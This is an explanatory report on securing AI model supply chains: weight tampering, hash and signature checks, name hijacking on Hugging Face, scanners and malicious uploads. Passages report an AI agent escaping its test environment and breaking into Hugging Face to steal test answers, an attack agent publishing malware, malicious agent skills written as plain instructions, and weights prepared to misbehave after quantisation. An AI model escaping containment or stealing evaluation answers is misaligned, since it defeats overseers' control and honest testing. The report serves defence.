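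Tampering can go undetected when a user compares the copy with their own conversion and ignores small differences. Liu and Tsai found that about two million small, evenly spread changes could pass as ordinary rounding in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They needed far fewer changes to alter a specific answer. By adjusting the numbers for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

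Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made the conversions match on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the model tested. This would make exact comparison practical for new files, but as of September 2026, llama.cpp, the main software for making GGUF files, didn't yet turn the step off by default.

The simplest solution is for Larkmoor to convert Fernhollow's weights itself. It downloads the signed weights, verifies them, quantises them on a machine it controls and signs the result for internal use. This takes extra disk space and some computing time, but nobody has to trust a volunteer or reproduce anyone else's settings.

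Larkmoor should still test the quantised copy as well as the original. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave after an honest GGUF quantisation.

### Checking the files each time a server starts

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, published in July 2026, examines how to check a model each time a new server downloads it in KServe, an open-source platform for running models. KServe runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

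Kubernetes administrators can require a valid signature on a container image before a server starts. But KServe often downloads the model afterwards, from a storage service or a hub. The signature check then doesn't cover the weights, and only the program that downloads them can check them.

The study measured the time it takes to add a SHA-256 check to the download:

| Size of the model | Download alone | Hashing during the download | Hashing afterwards |
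|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds (7.0% more) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds (53.4% more) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash data much faster than it arrived. A separate check afterwards has to read the files again. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so much of a 14 GB model was probably still in memory after the download. A 140 GB model had to be read back from disk at about 131 MB a second, which takes nearly 18 minutes. The measured delay was just under 20 minutes.

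A faster disk would shorten the second pass, so the 53.4% applies only to similar machines. The advantage of hashing during the download should hold wherever the disk or network is slower than the processor. These figures don't include the time to verify a signature, which the study leaves for later work.

The study's author has proposed adding such a check to KServe. An administrator could specify the expected hash, which would block any altered, damaged or outdated file. They could instead specify who must have signed the model, so that the publisher can release new versions without a change to the settings. This second option also needs the model's name and version, to block older releases and the publisher's other models.

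The server should also refuse to start if the signature file is missing or the check crashes. An attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature stored beside it. The proposal includes a mode that only warns, for teams still adding signatures to existing models, but in that mode the server still loads an altered model.

Larkmoor could also pack its internal copy into a container image, which Kubernetes can identify by hash and check before the server starts. Each machine then keeps the image and reuses it. In the study, a machine that already had a 140 GB model was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the model again from storage. The first download took about twice as long as an ordinary one because the machine saved the image and then unpacked it.

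A check at start-up doesn't detect later changes to the files. Another container with access to them could alter them, and if the model server restarts without repeating its download step, it loads the files again without checking them. Larkmoor should give the model server read-only access to the folder and give other containers no access.

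## What a hosting platform can check and enforce

Larkmoor can check Fernhollow's model before loading it, but many other people will download the same model without checking it. A model hub can protect all of them because every upload passes through it. The hub can also refuse a file or close the account that uploaded it, which Larkmoor can't do.

### Accounts and names

Suppose Fernhollow publishes its model on Hugging Face. An employee opens an account, creates an organisation and invites colleagues. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains how to change or revoke a colleague's membership. Its *Malware Scanning* page lists two-factor login, single sign-on and trusted publishing among the hub's security features. These three make it harder to take over Fernhollow's account, but they don't stop a stranger from opening a lookalike account.

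Anyone can create a Hugging Face organisation under any name that is not already taken. A Hugging Face employee confirmed this in the forum thread *Organization Verification*, replying to a company that had found strangers using its name and logo. Staff manually check that organisations are who they claim to be and give those that pass a "Verified" badge.

A missing badge is weak evidence of fraud. In another thread, *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a research company reported that the hub had approved one of the company's two organisations and refused the other. The employee got no email about the refusal and found out by accident.

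### Reusing an abandoned name

Most programs fetch a model by the owner's name and the model's name, such as `Fernhollow/small-model`. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that this is dangerous when the owner's account has been deleted, because Hugging Face let anyone register the old account name.

If Fernhollow deletes its organisation, programs that request its model get a "not found" error. An attacker can then register the organisation's old name and upload a malicious model under the original model's name. The programs will stop getting the error and load the attacker's model.

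A change of owner is harder to notice. Suppose another company buys Fernhollow and moves the model to its own organisation. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change their code. If the buyer then deletes the empty Fernhollow organisation, an attacker can register that name and upload a model under the old model's name. The redirect stops working, and programs that still use the old name receive the attacker's model without any interruption that might alert their users.

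Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face whose original owners had gone. Its researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing a program that connected back to the researchers. When they deployed these models, they got access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI, this access was to a dedicated container with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could claim. Unit 42 does not describe any criminal use of this method.

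Google now checks every day for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment. A hub could prevent the problem by never reissuing a name under which someone has published a model. A few newcomers would have to choose a different name, which is a minor inconvenience.

Users can protect themselves by pinning a commit. The impostor's repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails. Unit 42 also advises teams to search their code for model names, including in comments and default settings, which people tend to overlook.

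### What the scanners see

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file at each commit with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns users and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the owner removes it, the repository appears as safe again. But Git normally keeps old versions, so people who pinned an earlier commit may still receive the unsafe file.

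A scan can take a few minutes. A file with no result beside it may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing result doesn't mean the file passed.

ClamAV doesn't catch attacks that use pickle, so the hub lists the functions each pickle file imports, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding what is safe.

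The hub has since added scanners from other companies:

- Protect AI's Guardian looks for harmful pickle and Keras files, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes.
- JFrog, a software security company, examines the code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious.
- VirusTotal checks more than 2.2 million public repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.
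- Cisco provides an updated ClamAV engine with detection methods made for this purpose.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

The Malspark scan found five malicious models among about 3.27 million repositories. Suppose a scanner catches all five but also flags 0.1% of the clean repositories, an illustrative rate not measured from any real scanner.

False alarms: 3,270,000 × 0.001 = 3,270

Share of alarms that are correct: 5 ÷ (5 + 3,270) ≈ 0.0015, or one in 655

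If the hub blocked everything the scanner flagged, it would block 654 harmless repositories for each malicious one. Staff could review the alarms first, but at ten minutes each this would take one person 546 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work, and new commits would keep triggering more alarms.

A warning is less harmful than blocking, but it would still be wrong more than 99.8% of the time. Users would soon learn to ignore it, including on the five pages where it was right.

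Using several scanners helps only if the hub combines their results sensibly. Suppose it has five, each of which flags 0.1% of clean repositories and catches 60% of malicious ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| The hub acts when | Clean repositories flagged | Malicious repositories caught, out of five, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner raises an alarm | 16,300 | 4.9 |
| At least two agree | 33 | 4.6 |
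| All five agree | Almost none | 0.4 |

Real scanners' mistakes aren't independent, so requiring two alarms may work less well in practice than it does here. An unusual but harmless file may trigger false alarms from several scanners, and all five may miss a new attack technique. The rule would also discard a correct alarm from the only scanner that can parse a particular format.

Automatic blocking makes sense for near-certain findings, such as a file whose hash matches known malware. For weaker findings, the platform could keep the repository out of search results until someone has looked at it. Warnings are more useful if they state a fact, such as "loading this file runs Python code that reads stored passwords", because the fact is true and worth knowing even if the publisher meant no harm.

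Alarms are probably correct more often for new uploads, because the five exclude everything that Hugging Face had already removed. If one new repository in 10,000 were malicious, about one alarm in 11 would be correct, and reviewing alarms by hand would be much more worthwhile.

### The false "Privacy Filter"

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the model's description almost word for word. The copy included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

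The false model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which discovered the malware on 7 May, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. We therefore can't tell from the download count how many people ran the script.

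Reserving the name "OpenAI" wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the attackers used a different name. The hub could compare new descriptions with those of popular models, but people who publish legitimate quantised copies often reuse the original description too. A copied description together with an instruction to run a script is a better reason for a person to review the page than a copied description alone.

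Hugging Face's content policy forbids offering rewards for likes, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas. To enforce this, the hub could ignore likes from new accounts when ranking its trending list and keep new organisations off the list for their first few days, though honest newcomers would lose a little publicity.

Other registries have the same problem with borrowed popularity. In guidance for package registries, Larson warns about "star-jacking", in which a publisher links a package to someone else's popular project so that the package's page displays that project's stars. A registry can hide the star count until the publisher proves a connection to the project.

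Scanning the upload was difficult because the repository didn't contain the password-stealing program. Its script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what the script did without a new commit. But HiddenLayer found six repositories, uploaded under another account on 24 April, whose scripts used the same web address. The scripts had different hashes, so a blocklist of known file hashes wouldn't have linked them. If the hub had known the first six were malicious, it could have searched other uploads for the address and found the seventh.

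### An AI agent publishes malware

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described malicious models that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

The first model was presented as a version of Llama but contained code to steal passwords and keys from the server that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face.

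Five hours later, the same account, which had been renamed, published a model containing only Python code and settings, with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them were tests, and JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

A "model" that has custom code but no weights is unusual enough for a hub to check by hand. The hub also needs to tie restrictions to an account's permanent number, which stayed the same here when the account's name changed.

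The malware sent stolen data out through Hugging Face's ordinary upload system, using an access token written into the code. Hugging Face could therefore help people who had already downloaded the model by revoking the token, which would stop every copy that relied on it from sending data out this way. Companies can also let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Quick removal works less well against attackers who plan for it. At the end of November, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that normally host AI demonstrations) that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led to password-stealing malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the attackers worked in waves and had new pages ready by the time old ones disappeared.

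The 3,501 Hugging Face pages came from 175 accounts, most of them registered the year before, so a minimum account age would have stopped few of the accounts. All the pages appeared on one day, an average of 20 per account, and a daily limit of five new pages per account would still have let through 875. Checking for the same text and links across accounts would probably have been more effective. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported the whole group.

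### Takedown and notice

Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This warns other visitors but also alerts the attacker, so it is better to write to the hub's security team about malware. Owners who think the hub removed their work by mistake can send a complaint, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

Neither of Hugging Face's pages on moderation and malware scanning mentions notifying people who have already downloaded a malicious file. Someone who requests a removed model again may see only an error, much like the one shown when an honest publisher deletes their work.

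After the Privacy Filter case, HiddenLayer published the warning itself. Besides the usual advice to reinstall the system and change passwords, it told anyone who had run the script on Windows not to log in to anything on that computer before reinstalling. It also told them to end their browser sessions, because a thief can use a stolen session to get in without the password or second login factor.

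A hub can reach more of the people who downloaded a withdrawn file than a security company's blog can. It could email the accounts that downloaded the file and leave a warning at the repository's old address. Many people download without logging in, so the hub should also publish a machine-readable list of withdrawn files' hashes. Its download library could then refuse to load a bad copy already on a user's disk. Unlike publishing hashes, emailing users would require the hub to record who downloaded what, which some would consider an invasion of privacy.

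### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the system that processes uploaded data. The attacker then took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

The company found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and it confirmed that its published software was clean.

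The attacker turned out to be an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent escaped its test environment and apparently broke into the hub to steal the test answers. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

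These findings are reassuring, but as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the absence of an unauthorized package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. According to the timeline, the agent tried to move into the company's source-control systems. A team that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could check its own downloads without relying on the hub's investigation.

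The break-in also shows why a hub should isolate the machines that process uploads. To scan a file or preview a dataset, the hub has to open something a stranger sent, so the machines that do this shouldn't hold credentials for anything else.

### Signatures that survive a compromised hub

Suppose an attacker controls the hub and replaces Fernhollow's weights. Whether users can detect this depends on who made the signature and where they learned whose signature to expect:

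| What the user checks | Attacker can change stored files only | Attacker also controls the hub's accounts and signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhollow's signature, against an identity from its own website | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| A hash the user recorded before the attack | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| The hub's signature | Detects the change | **Misses it** |

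Fernhollow's signature still works because its key, or the login it uses with Sigstore, is outside the hub. The signature doesn't help if the user took the expected identity from the model's page on the hub, because the attacker can edit that page.

As with Kaggle's prototype, an attacker who controls the hub's signing service can get a valid signature on anything. The hub's signature still helps detect tampering by someone who alters a copy on another site, or who gains access to the hub's storage but not its signing key.

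Hugging Face also lets publishers sign their commits with GPG. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, this addresses a weakness in Git, which accepts any name and email address as the author of a commit. If the signature matches a public key in the publisher's account, the website marks the commit "Verified". This badge is separate from the one for organisations. Signing is optional, and an unsigned commit has no mark.

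The badge can't protect users from a compromised hub, because the hub decides whether to display it. Users can check the signature themselves with Git, but they need the publisher's public key. In the thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face said it had no feature for publishing these keys and didn't know when it might add one. Fernhollow should therefore put its key on its own website. For large weight files, the signed commit normally contains only a small text file with the file's hash, so users also have to hash the weights they downloaded and compare the two hashes.

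### Add-ons for AI agents

People also download add-ons for AI agents. One kind, a skill, is a set of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. ClawHub is a registry of skills and plugins for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

A malicious skill, like a malicious chat template, can do its harm through plain-English instructions, which an ordinary antivirus scan won't catch.

ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* asks publishers to declare which permissions and settings a skill needs, and users can report a skill that asks for more than it declares. Reviewers can check for requests that a skill has no reason to make, such as a weather skill asking for the password to a company's cloud account.

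When ClawHub finds a serious problem, it can hide the listing and hold the publisher's later releases for review. It emails publishers whose release a scanner has labelled malicious, and they can download the scan results and submit a corrected version. Sharing the results is fair to honest publishers, who need to know what caused a false alarm, but it also shows attackers what to change. A reviewer should therefore look more closely at the next version from the same account.

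ClawHub tells users not to install a release that it has held or hidden. An agent choosing its own add-ons may never see that advice, so the installer has to block such releases automatically. The agent should also ask a person before adding anything new.

Google's Model Garden, the part of Vertex AI that offers ready-made models, shows how a selective catalogue differs from two open ones:

| | Hugging Face | Google's Model Garden | ClawHub |
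|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add something | Anyone with an account | Google chooses which Hugging Face models to verify for deployment | Open to publishers |
| Protection of names | Manual badge for organisations; others could reuse deleted names in 2025 | Daily search for models whose owners have gone | Users can report impersonation and names registered in bad faith |
| What a good mark means | "Verified" organisation: staff confirmed who it is | Green tick: Google confirmed that the model can be deployed | "Pass": the result of a security audit |
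| What happens to a bad entry | A warning, or removal | Google blocks deployment if the owner has gone | ClawHub holds, hides or withdraws it |

The marks are easy to misread. Google's tick means that a model will run on Google's service, and Unit 42 found the tick on models whose names an attacker could take over.

### Should hubs require signatures and verified names?

Hugging Face lets people publish without signing anything or proving who they are. A stricter hub could require signatures and proof of identity. This would make it harder for strangers to impersonate a company by using its name and logo, and it would give investigators a name to start from after an attack.

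Requiring signatures would achieve little on its own. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. The benefit comes from checking the publisher's identity and showing it clearly enough for users to notice that the publisher isn't OpenAI.

Criminals can buy identities, but requiring a verified identity for each account would make mass campaigns more expensive. At the 2018 underground price of $299 for a basic code-signing certificate, identities for the 175 accounts in the Roblox campaign would have cost about $52,000. That might have discouraged a mass campaign whose pages lasted only a few days, but not an attacker with one valuable target. Criminals would also have more reason to steal verified accounts.

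Identity checks would burden honest publishers too, as they did Notepad++, which faced months of delay. Some researchers need to publish anonymously, for instance because their government or employer objects to their work. A student who shares one small model may give up. The hub would also have to check a huge number of people, and its manual process has already refused at least one organisation that described itself as genuine.

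A mark of approval can also falsely reassure users, as TrustConnect's certificate did. If every model carried one, users might stop checking whose name was on it.

The usefulness of a universal rule would depend on how many attackers impersonate someone. The fake Privacy Filter copied a known company's product, but the Roblox pages offered tools that users had no reason to expect from any particular publisher. In attacks like the Roblox ones, a verified name would mostly help after the damage was done.

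A hub can get much of the benefit of identity checks without requiring legal names from everyone. It can demand proof of identity from accounts that claim to represent a company, and from new publishers before their work appears on the trending list. Everyone else could stay anonymous but sign each release with the same key, as Android developers do with their apps. Download programs could store that key and stop if it changes. This would also protect existing users from someone who takes over an abandoned name, because the new owner wouldn't have the old key. Publishers who lose their keys would need a recovery process, and the hub would have to make it as hard to abuse as the original login.
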